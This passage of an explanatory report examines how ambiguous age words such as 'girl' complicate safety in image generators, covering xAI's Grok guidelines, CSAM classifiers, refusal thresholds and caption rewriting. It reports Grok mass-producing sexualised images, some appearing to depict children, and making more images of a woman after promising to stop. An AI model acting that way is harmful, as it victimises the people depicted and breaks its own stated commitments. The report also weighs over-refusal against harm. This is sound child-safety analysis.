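Training on whole captions also avoids some problems with single words. "Shoots" means different things in "a photographer shoots a wedding" and in a description of a murder, and the encoder can in principle redirect only the second. But someone must still decide which captions are unsafe. Poppi and colleagues used the twenty categories from Safe Latent Diffusion, so their definition of unsafe content started from much the same list of words.

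SafeCLIP does little about words that don't specify age. "A student in a library" is a safe caption, so the preservation objective trains the encoder to keep the caption's original vector. If the image network associates that vector with both teenagers and adults, it will continue to do so. Friedrich and colleagues measured fewer unsafe images with SafeCLIP, but mostly on adversarial prompts.

Later versions try to limit the side effects. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) aims to preserve more of what CLIP already learned, and *ShieldCLIP* (2026) extends the training data to 195,000 sets and adapts text encoders used by both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL. These methods are designed for CLIP, which many newer image generators don't use.

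A more basic drawback, according to *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025), is that a model that has unlearned unsafe concepts is less able to distinguish safe from unsafe content. The paper proposes teaching the model to recognise the difference instead. This matters because developers also use CLIP to filter data. If an encoder gives a harmful caption and a harmless one nearly the same vector, a filter that relies on those vectors can't remove one and keep the other.

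## Written safety rules that rest on ambiguous words

A company can also write its safety rules in full sentences and have an AI model apply them to each request. Unlike a keyword list, these rules can include guidance on how to read an ambiguous word. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote such guidance about the word "girl" for its chatbot, Grok.

### xAI's instructions for Grok

Belanger (2026), in *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”*, an article for Ars Technica, reported on safety guidelines that xAI had published on GitHub, a site for sharing software. A GitHub user called pre63 had saved a copy as *Safety Instructions* in December 2025. In it, xAI gave these rules priority over all other instructions. Three of them matter here:

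- Grok should refuse queries that show "clear intent" to engage in prohibited activities and answer queries that don't. The first prohibited activity is creating or distributing CSAM, "including any fictional depictions".
- Grok should "assume good intent" and not make worst-case assumptions "without evidence". xAI gave two examples: "teenage" or "girl" "does not necessarily imply underage", and AI-generated invoices are not necessarily fraudulent.
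- Grok should not enforce any additional content policies. Fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes is unrestricted.

The sentence about "girl" is true, because people often use the word for adults. "Teenage" covers ages 13 to 19, so it also includes some adults. But the sentence doesn't indicate how likely a particular request is to concern a minor, or how low that likelihood must be before the model should comply.

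The ban on CSAM has a related gap because it depends on the user's intent. If a request is ambiguous and shows no clear sign of bad intent, the instructions direct Grok to answer it, even if the resulting image might show a minor. Alex Georges, whose company AetherLab sells safety systems for AI products, told Belanger that "clear intent" has no practical meaning for a chatbot. Georges added that even if every user meant well, a model could still produce harmful images because of associations in its training data, such as a link between an everyday activity and younger-looking people or more revealing clothes.

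xAI had defended its approach in August 2025. According to Belanger, the company acknowledged that malicious intent is hard to distinguish from curiosity, but said that Grok could decline requests with clear intent without blocking people who were merely curious. X, the social network that hosts Grok, declined to comment on the guidelines. Its safety team had already responded to the wider scandal by blaming users who prompted Grok to make CSAM and warning that they could lose their accounts and face legal consequences, as Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports.

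xAI kept the same standard in later models. Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) describes training the model to refuse requests that show "a clear intent" to break the law, but not to be too quick to refuse sensitive or controversial ones.

### The images on X

The guidelines attracted attention because Grok was producing sexualised images on a very large scale. In late December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users edit any posted image with one click. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), a report by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, estimated how many sexualised images Grok made from 29 December to 8 January. It used a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made in those 11 days.

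An AI tool labelled 12,995 of the sampled images as photorealistic and sexualised, which suggests a total of about 3 million. The centre also identified 101 sexualised images in the sample that appeared to show children, which suggests a total of about 23,000. Because that estimate is based on only 101 images, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

"Sexualised" included pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, so most of these images were probably legal in many countries. The count of children may be too low, since reviewers counted only people who were clearly under 18. That would tend to exclude older teenagers, whose age is hardest to judge.

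Another group, AI Forensics, examined 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January. Fortune (2026) reports that 2% showed someone who appeared to be "18 or younger". About 30 of those images showed young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. The 2% can't be compared directly with the other group's 0.5%, which covers only sexualised images of children, because "18 or younger" includes 18-year-olds, who are legally adults, and the 2% also includes images that weren't sexualised.

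X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January. By then, governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations, according to The New York Times (2026). The complaint of one woman who went to court, Ashley St. Clair, doesn't depend on what "girl" means. She said in PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that Grok had acknowledged her lack of consent and promised to stop, but then made more images of her.

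None of this shows that the sentence about "girl" caused the images. Tech Policy Press' *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok’s Undressing Fiasco* suggests that the sentence may have influenced the model. This is plausible, but there are several reasons to doubt it.

Many of the images were edits of existing photographs. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* describes requests that referred to the person in the photograph only as "her". In such cases the photograph shows how old the person looks, so the model doesn't have to interpret "girl" or "teenage". The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not analyse the prompts or separate edits from images made from text alone, so its figures can't show how often either word appeared.

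The guidelines xAI published may also have differed from the ones the image system received. In July 2025, the software developer Simon Willison noted that xAI updated its published prompts by hand and that they lacked a passage the company had blamed for an earlier incident. xAI could check how often the two words occurred in the requests that led to prohibited images. If they were rare, rewriting the sentence would have prevented few of those images.

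### How certain a system should be before it refuses

A company can have its model read an age-ambiguous word charitably, as xAI did, or treat the person as possibly a minor whenever the request is sexual. The choice makes no difference for most requests, such as one for a picture of a girl reading in a library, where a child and a young woman are both acceptable. The two policies conflict only when the image would be illegal if the person were a minor.

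The argument for reading the word charitably is that most people who use it mean no harm, and many mean an adult. A cautious system refuses some lawful requests and may seem to accuse the user of something terrible. The argument for caution is that a wrongly refused user only loses an image or has to rephrase the request, whereas a wrongly accepted request can produce an illegal sexual image of a child.

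A simple decision rule makes this comparison explicit. Let p be the probability that complying would produce prohibited content, H the harm if it does, and B the benefit of complying if it doesn't. Refusing is better when

p · H > (1 − p) · B

which is the same as

p > 1 / (1 + H/B)

The threshold therefore depends only on how large the harm is compared with the benefit.

| Harm divided by benefit | Refuse when p is above |
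|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the system should refuse whenever the probability that the word refers to a minor is above 1%. "Does not necessarily imply underage" means only that this probability is below 100%, so it can't settle whether to comply. For "teenage", the probability can be far above 1%. Five of the seven ages from 13 to 19 are under 18, so if people used the word equally often for each age, it would refer to a minor about 71% of the time.

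The same formula helps to explain why xAI's principle is more reasonable when applied to its other example, an AI-generated invoice. Such an invoice isn't necessarily fraudulent either, but a fake one usually does limited harm that its victim can reverse, and businesses have many legitimate uses for invoices. The threshold for refusing is therefore much higher, and the probability of fraud is probably well below it.

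The instruction not to assume the worst "without evidence" has a similar problem, because it suggests that a request is acceptable until something in it points to a minor. But if the word alone puts p above the threshold, the model should comply only if there is evidence that the person is an adult.

Context can provide such evidence, but the evidence may have to be very strong. In an earlier example with invented numbers, 60% of the images captioned "student" showed minors, and adding "lecture hall" reduced their share to about 7%. That would be good enough for an ordinary picture of students, but it is seven times the 1% threshold for content that must not show a minor. Reducing the share from 60% to 1% would take a phrase about 150 times as likely to appear with adults as with minors.

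The formula also applies to a standard of "clear intent". Suppose "clear" means that the model is 90% sure. Refusing only above 90% makes sense if the harm is one-ninth of the benefit, which nobody would accept for CSAM. Such a high threshold is easier to defend for punishing users than for refusing requests, because a false accusation can do serious damage. OpenAI partly separates these decisions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that an attempt to find abusive material in ChatGPT now leads to a warning and a 24-hour pause, while repeated violations can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities.

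The p in the formula also has to include the chance that the model makes a mistake, so estimating the user's intent is not enough. A user can ask for an adult and mean it, and still get a picture of someone who looks 16, as Castleman and Korolova found for some images with a stated age of 18.

The rule has weaknesses. Nobody can measure H/B, and many people would reject any attempt to weigh CSAM against a user's convenience. But a system that refused every request with a risk above zero could hardly draw people at all, so even an absolute prohibition needs a threshold in practice. The threshold should probably be far below 1%. If a service complied with a million requests, each with just under a 1% chance of producing a prohibited image, it would be expected to produce almost 10,000 of them.

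A system can sometimes ask a question instead of complying or refusing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its written rules for how its models should behave, advises models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate. A question works well for "crane", because the user knows which kind they want and has no reason to lie. It works less well for age in a sexual request, because a user can falsely answer "adult", and even a truthful answer doesn't control how old the person in the image will look.

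### Harmless requests and images that get blocked

xAI's concern about over-refusal, which means rejecting harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, has some basis. Its guidelines for Grok gave "How to take down social media?" as an example of a figurative or joking question. A filter that reacted to "take down" might treat it as a planned attack. A charitable reading suits such cases because the alternative meaning is unlikely and the answer would be of little use to an attacker.

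Word lists cause this problem even for people who work on child safety. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for software developers recommends blocking keywords, among other protections. A note in the guide's own file switches off two automatic profanity checks because the guide "necessarily discusses sexual abuse". Those checks only help writers with style, so switching them off did no harm. A teacher, doctor or abuse survivor who runs into a similar filter in a chatbot usually can't switch it off.

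The number of harmless prompts a rule blocks for each harmful one depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. Suppose a million prompts contain the word "girl" and one in a thousand seeks prohibited content. Blocking the word would stop those 1,000 prompts along with 999,000 harmless ones. If 2% of the harmless prompts had some sexual meaning, a rule that required both the word and a sexual request would block about 20,000 of them. This rule would also miss harmful requests that used other words, and the system would still have to recognise which requests were sexual.

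Filters that check images instead of words can still raise false alarms. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three widely used classifiers for sexual content. The classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. A company that replaced a ban on the word "girl" with one of these classifiers might still block harmless pictures of women more often than harmless pictures of men.

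OpenAI estimated that its new CSAM classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If that estimate is right, at least about 48 of every 100 images the existing tool flagged were false alarms, which staff would have had to review.

A fair test of a written rule would include harmful and harmless requests that share the same ambiguous words. It would report both how often the model accepts the harmful requests and how often it refuses the harmless ones, because a company can hide either error by reporting only the other. For example, a model that refuses every request never produces prohibited content, but it also refuses every harmless request.

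### Rules that judge the image

Checking the finished image avoids the need to decide what "girl" meant in the prompt. It can also catch mistakes the image generator makes when the prompt is clear. Georges recommended that systems separate from the generator check both prompts and outputs, because the generator's learned associations could also affect its checks of its own images. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes checks on the request, on any image the user uploads and on the generated image before the user sees it. The check on uploads matters most for edits like those on X, where the photograph may show a child the text doesn't mention.

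Developers build classifiers that recognise new CSAM in two main ways. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, some train a model on confirmed abuse images, which only authorised organisations may hold. Others combine a nudity detector with software that estimates age. This combination needs no illegal training material, but it can miss abuse when the child's face isn't visible or the image contains no explicit nudity. It also relies directly on apparent age, which is least certain for people in their late teens.

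OpenAI trained its classifier on real cases, with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports of CSAM in the United States. The company offers the classifier free to vetted organisations. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document that describes how a model works, how well it performs and where it fails. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. ROOST makes free safety software and helped OpenAI distribute the classifier, so it isn't neutral.

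The most worrying result is a racial gap in detection. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed images in the first group 2.5 to 4 times as often.

One possible explanation is that the classifier, like some image generators and human observers, overestimates Black children's ages. Another is that its training data contained too few images of Black children. The detection rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and a developer would need to know which is right to fix the problem.

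The classifier was also weaker on images of the youngest children, according to ROOST. Uncertainty about whether someone has turned 18 can't explain that, since nobody would mistake a very young child for an adult. An image classifier can thus fail for reasons unrelated to ambiguous ages or words. OpenAI had not yet tested this classifier on video.

Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results that are hard to compare. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image generators, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM. The video company invideo AI banned users in one in four flagged cases. SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases of drawings or animations that sexualised children. The first two figures measure how often flags were justified, though by different standards, and the third is a detection rate.

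The share of correct flags also depends on how rare CSAM is on a service. Imagine a classifier that catches 85% of illegal images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In a test set where half the images are illegal, 99.9% of its flags are correct. If one uploaded image in 10,000 is illegal, only 8% of the same classifier's flags are correct. ROOST notes that the model card includes a warning about this difference between test data and real traffic.

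A check on the image changes the decision about the prompt as well. Suppose the check catches a share d of prohibited images and wrongly blocks a share f of the others. If a blocked image does neither harm nor good, refusing the prompt is better when

p · (1 − d) · H > (1 − p) · (1 − f) · B

With H/B at 99, d at 90% and f at 5%, the threshold for refusing rises from 1% to about 8.8%. The system can accept more ambiguous prompts because it will stop most bad results. If d is only 60%, close to OpenAI's detection rate for images tagged as Black, the threshold is about 2.3%. A company that relaxed its prompt rules based on an average detection rate would protect some children less than others.

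The check may also be weakest where the prompt is most ambiguous. Kireev and colleagues' annotators eventually agreed nearly every time on whether a picture showed a child, but most of those pictures were not of people close to 18. A prompt that doesn't make clear whether someone is 16 or 20 is likely to produce a face that could be either age.

An image rule can deal with this by including a safety margin, which is hard to build into a word like "girl". British shops do something similar when they ask alcohol buyers who look under 25 for proof of age. Suppose software estimates the age of people who look 17 to most viewers, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. A rule that allowed sexual images of anyone estimated to be at least 18 would let through about 37% of these people. Raising the limit to 25 would reduce that to about 0.4%, but it would also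 block many lawful images of adults in their early twenties. If the software overestimated the ages of Black children, the same margin would protect them less.

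## Rewriting captions and prompts to remove ambiguity

Checks on prompts and images leave a model's ambiguous training captions unchanged, but developers can replace those captions before training. They can also have a language model rewrite each user's prompt before the image generator receives it. Both methods can clarify whether "crane" means the bird or the machine. If a text doesn't give a person's age, though, the model writing the new caption or prompt has to guess it or leave it out.

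### How recaptioning works

In recaptioning, a vision-language model, which can write text about an image, describes each training image, and the description replaces the alt-text. OpenAI popularised the method with DALL-E 3 in 2023. Betker, Goh and colleagues suspected in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* that image generators ignored words or confused their meanings because of poor captions. For example, the alt-text for a picture of a quilt and an iron was "is he finished...just about!"

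The researchers built their captioning model in two stages. They first trained a language model to predict each piece of a caption, t_j, from the pieces before it and from CLIP's vector for the image, F(i). Training maximised

Σ_j log P(t_j | t_1, …, t_{j−1}, F(i))

This model had learned from existing captions and, like them, left out details. The researchers therefore trained one version further on short captions that described only the main subject, and another on long captions that also covered the background, colours and style.

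They then trained identical image generators on different captions. Both kinds of new caption gave slightly better results than the originals in tests with ordinary captions, and much better results in tests with long ones. They trained DALL-E 3 on 95% new captions and 5% original ones, including the originals to stop the image generator from picking up quirks of the captioning model, such as starting every caption with "a".

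In *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2024) wrote new captions for about 1.3 billion images from DataComp, using a captioning model built on Meta's LLaMA-3. The average caption grew from about 10 words to 49. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, rated the new captions 4.14 out of 5 for quality and accuracy, compared with 3.71 for the originals.

The new caption for "Deluxe Twin Room" describes a modern hotel room with a large bed and omits the ambiguous word "twin". But the new caption for "Western Kingbird" describes a small grey and yellow bird, which is clear but no longer names the species. This loss of names made CLIP models much less accurate. A model trained only on the new captions correctly classified 36.0% of the images in a standard test, compared with 69.7% for one trained only on the originals. If a captioning model describes a crane as "a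 tall grey bird", the caption is no longer ambiguous, but the image generator has one fewer example of what "crane" means.

Some developers try to keep names from the original web text. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes giving the captioning model that text along with the image if the two match moderately well. This also preserves context, but it could preserve an ambiguous "girl" too.

Newer captions are more accurate. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) splits captions into separate claims and has two AI judges check each claim against the image. The judges found no support for 17.7% and 21.9% of the claims in the first 64 words of the 2024 DataComp captions, compared with 3.5% and 8.1% for the researchers' own captions of the same images.

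Captions depend on the instructions as well as the model. When Oh and colleagues told the same captioning model to write in the style of a user's prompt instead of asking it for detail, the first 64 words contained about 15 claims instead of 11, and the share of unsupported claims rose slightly. The audit checked only what the captions stated, so it didn't penalize omissions, such as a person's age.

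### One caption, four new versions

*How to Train your Text-to-Image Model* (Brack, Katakol and colleagues, 2025) compares captions for the same million LAION images. One image shows somebody on a cliff above a fjord. Its alt-text begins "Www Alone Girl Wallpapers Com", which looks like a website's address, so "girl" may not have been meant to describe this person.

| Caption | Word for the person |
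|---|---|
| Original alt-text | "Girl" |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | "Man" |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | "Person" |
| InternVL2 76B, long version | "Figure" |
| InternVL2 76B, short version | "Person" |

All four new captions describe the scene more clearly, and none keeps the ambiguous word "girl". But the smallest model introduced "man", a guess that the person is male and an adult, and the other captions give neither gender nor age. The person's age is therefore still uncertain after recaptioning.

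Such choices can affect what an image generator draws. Brack and colleagues trained copies of an early version of Stable Diffusion on the same images with different captions, then generated pictures of people in 150 occupations. The share of men in these pictures depended on the captions, and with InternVL2's long captions it came close to the share in the training images. The researchers did not test age this way, but a captioning model that often called young women "girls" could plausibly shift the ages of the people generated.

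### Whether captioning models state ages

Published captioning instructions often omit age. The one in *Lens* covers colour, texture, posture, the number of objects and the names of celebrities. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) lists the subject, quantity, colours, composition and style, among other things. The instruction in the supplement to *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model* (2025) is to describe the objects and scene.

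A captioning model can still imply an age through its choice of noun. Microsoft says its image-captioning service uses "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" by default, and its *Overview* of the service warns that captions occasionally label an adult woman as "girl". Customers can have the service replace all four words with "person", which avoids mistakes about gender but also removes any indication of age.

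Captioning models sometimes guess a broad age group and sometimes avoid giving one. How often they do either is unclear. Oh and colleagues sorted claims into eight types, such as objects, counts and lighting, but had no separate type for age.

Even a low error rate could matter, because a captioning model describes every woman in the dataset, including those whose alt-text never said "girl". Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of girls under 18 and 5,000 of women:

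| Source of captions | Girls called "girl" | Women called "girl" | Women among all "girl" pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-text | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| Captioning model that mislabels 1% of women | 900 | 50 | 5% |
| Captioning model that mislabels 5% of women | 900 | 250 | 22% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that recaptioning could remove much of the ambiguity in "girl" or almost none of it. The remaining errors would probably involve women who look close to 18.

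The captioning model may also have learned its vocabulary from web captions. Li and colleagues' model used CLIP's image encoder, and part of its training data came from LAION. It could therefore repeat some of the usage that recaptioning is supposed to remove.

If recaptioning did make "girl" mean almost only children, some filters and erasure methods would work better, because the word would be a more precise target. But people would still use "girl" for adults in their prompts, so someone who typed it wanting a picture of a 25-year-old would be more likely than before to get a child.

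### Expanding the user's prompt

Recaptioning also creates a problem with short prompts. Betker and colleagues note that a model trained on long descriptions adapts to them and can do poorly on other kinds of text. Brack and colleagues found that training on long captions made the images from very short prompts blander and more alike, often with plain grey backgrounds. Varying the length of the training captions reduced the problem.

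OpenAI's solution was to have GPT-4 expand short prompts into long ones. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT did this whenever a request was relatively vague. ChatGPT also rewrote prompts to enforce policy, for example by removing the names of public figures and adding details about people the user hadn't described.

A language model can settle the meaning of an ambiguous word by expanding the prompt. If a user types "bass", the model might describe a fish leaping out of a lake, which rules out the guitar. Kaskov and colleagues tested how well expanding prompts prevents an image generator from drawing two meanings of a word at once.

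They built their test as follows:

1. Two language models proposed 330 words with 765 meanings. Linguists kept 171 words whose meanings were common, clearly different and easy to draw, and the team gave each meaning a definition in English and Russian.
2. Eleven open image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion, FLUX and PixArt, each made 50 images from every word on its own. That came to 94,050 images.
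3. Between three and nine people looked at each image and marked which meanings it showed. They failed to reach sufficient agreement on about one image in ten.
4. The researchers calculated the duplication rate, the percentage of images that showed more than one meaning.

The share of images showing more than one meaning ranged from 2.9% for CogView 4 to 7.0% for Playground 2.5. CogView 4's low rate is less impressive than it looks, because about a quarter of its images showed none of the listed meanings. The rate varied far more between words than between models. Across all the models, it was 59.5% for "heel" and 2.5% for "crane".

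The researchers then had Qwen3, a language model, expand each word into a prompt of one or two sentences. Because human labelling was expensive, they tested this on only one image generator, PixArt Alpha.

| Result for PixArt Alpha | Single word | Expanded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| More than one meaning, human judgement | 5.54% | 5.03% |
| More than one meaning, automatic judgement | 9.58% | 5.66% |
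| None of the listed meanings, human judgement | 29.7% | 10.7% |

People judged that duplication fell by only about 9% of its original level. With about 8,550 images in each group, a difference that small could be due to chance. The automatic judge showed a 41% reduction, but it is less trustworthy because its answers matched human judgements on only about 92% of images, while always answering "no duplication" would have matched on about 95%. The clearest benefit was that far more images showed one of the word's listed meanings.

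Expanding prompts may have made images more likely to mix meanings for some words. With expanded prompts, 80% of PixArt's images for "spring" showed more than one meaning, while the average for all eleven models without expansion was 16.2%. A description of water flowing through a meadow in April would include both the water and the season.

This test also couldn't show whether users got the meaning they wanted, because their intended meaning can't be determined from a single word. If every expanded prompt for "bass" described a fish, the duplication rate would be zero, but users who wanted the instrument would get the wrong picture.

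In a second experiment, each prompt had one correct meaning. Many image generators work best in English, so software often translates prompts from other languages first, which can make a clear word ambiguous. Russian has separate words for a social date and the fruit, but both become "date". The researchers took 37 meanings of 17 such words and generated images with Playground 2.5. Without expansion, half of the images showed a meaning the Russian word doesn't have. When a language model expanded the Russian prompt before translation, that share fell to 22%, and duplication fell from 16.5% to 8.9%.

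The results still varied by word. For the Russian word for cane (the plant), expansion cut the share of wrong meanings from 94% to zero. For "table" in the sense of a chart, every image was wrong before and after expansion. When the intended meaning was a fingernail, expansion raised the share of wrong meanings from zero to 34%.

Expansion helped more here because translation would have lost information in the Russian word. The same approach might preserve the difference between Swedish "flicka" and "tjej", which both become "girl" in English. When a user types "girl" in English, there may be no such information to preserve.

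### What a rewriting model adds about people

A rewriting model that describes a person in detail has to make assumptions about what the user left unstated. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared four image generators that process prompts with a language model and four that use older text encoders. They gave each one 1,024 prompts, most of them about people in various occupations, and measured how far the results were from an even mix of gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. They left any attribute specified in a prompt out of the score.

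The systems with language models produced more skewed results. An even mix isn't always the right standard, though, especially for age, since few botanists are teenagers. The two groups of systems also differed in other ways, so the language models may not explain the gap. Park and colleagues got better evidence by changing one part of a system. When they removed the hidden instruction that some systems use to guide how the language model interprets a prompt, the encoded prompts became less strongly associated with gender.

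The researchers also converted the encoded prompts back into words. The resulting text often mentioned a gender or other personal details that the user hadn't given, and these details matched the generated image 64% of the time. That isn't very strong evidence for an attribute like gender, where chance alone could produce a match about half the time.

Rewriting captions doesn't necessarily remove such associations, because a frozen text encoder doesn't learn from the new captions. Friedrich and colleagues found that the choice of encoder affected unsafe output even after they had removed flagged images.

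Rewriting can also reduce bias. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) reports that, in tests with Stable Diffusion 3.5, rewriting raised the share of people of colour in pictures of various jobs from 25.4% to around 55% with most of the language models used to rewrite the prompts. But sometimes none of the language models predicted which bias the image generator would show, so they didn't correct it.

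Methods for increasing diversity can conflict with safety when they vary age. Park and colleagues propose FairPro, in which a language model writes a hidden instruction for each prompt. The method keeps whatever the user specified and encourages variety in the rest, including age. That is reasonable for a picture of people in a park, but if a picture must show only adults, the method would need a fixed minimum age, whether or not the user mentioned one.

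### An age the user didn't choose

Suppose a user asks for "a student in a library" and the rewriting model changes this to "a 20-year-old student in a library". This is sensible, but it is also a safety decision, because it determines whether the picture should show an adult. A user who sees only the image won't know that the model added an age. Someone who wanted a school pupil may think the image generator made a mistake, and someone who wanted an adult won't know that another request might have produced a 16-year-old.

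OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that automatic rewriting can change a prompt's meaning, introduce bias or go against what the user wants. Early versions of its system sometimes added people to scenes that weren't supposed to have any. OpenAI tested whether the rewriting model added gender and race correctly, but the description of the tests doesn't mention age. Age was worth checking too, because DALL-E 3 tended to draw young-looking people by default.

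Adding an age to the prompt works only if the image generator has learned what that age looks like. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) warns that rewriting a prompt can't restore information missing from the training captions. The two remedies therefore depend on each other. If a captioning model calls everyone a "person", the image generator has few examples to learn the difference between 16 and 20 from, and rewriting the prompt to say "20-year-old" may have little effect.

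Developers could reduce some of this ambiguity by asking captioning models to describe apparent age in broad groups and allowing "unclear" as an answer. For many people in their late teens, "unclear" would be more honest than a guess, and developers could treat those images cautiously when they filter the data. They would still need to test accuracy across demographic groups, since both people and AI models can misjudge the ages of Black children.

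Making the rewriting visible would also help. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system that stores the original prompt, the rewritten versions and the reasons for the changes. A company could keep similar records of changes to ages in prompts and show users any age it had added. Safety checks should cover both the original and rewritten prompts, because rewriting may remove a detail that made the original request unacceptable.
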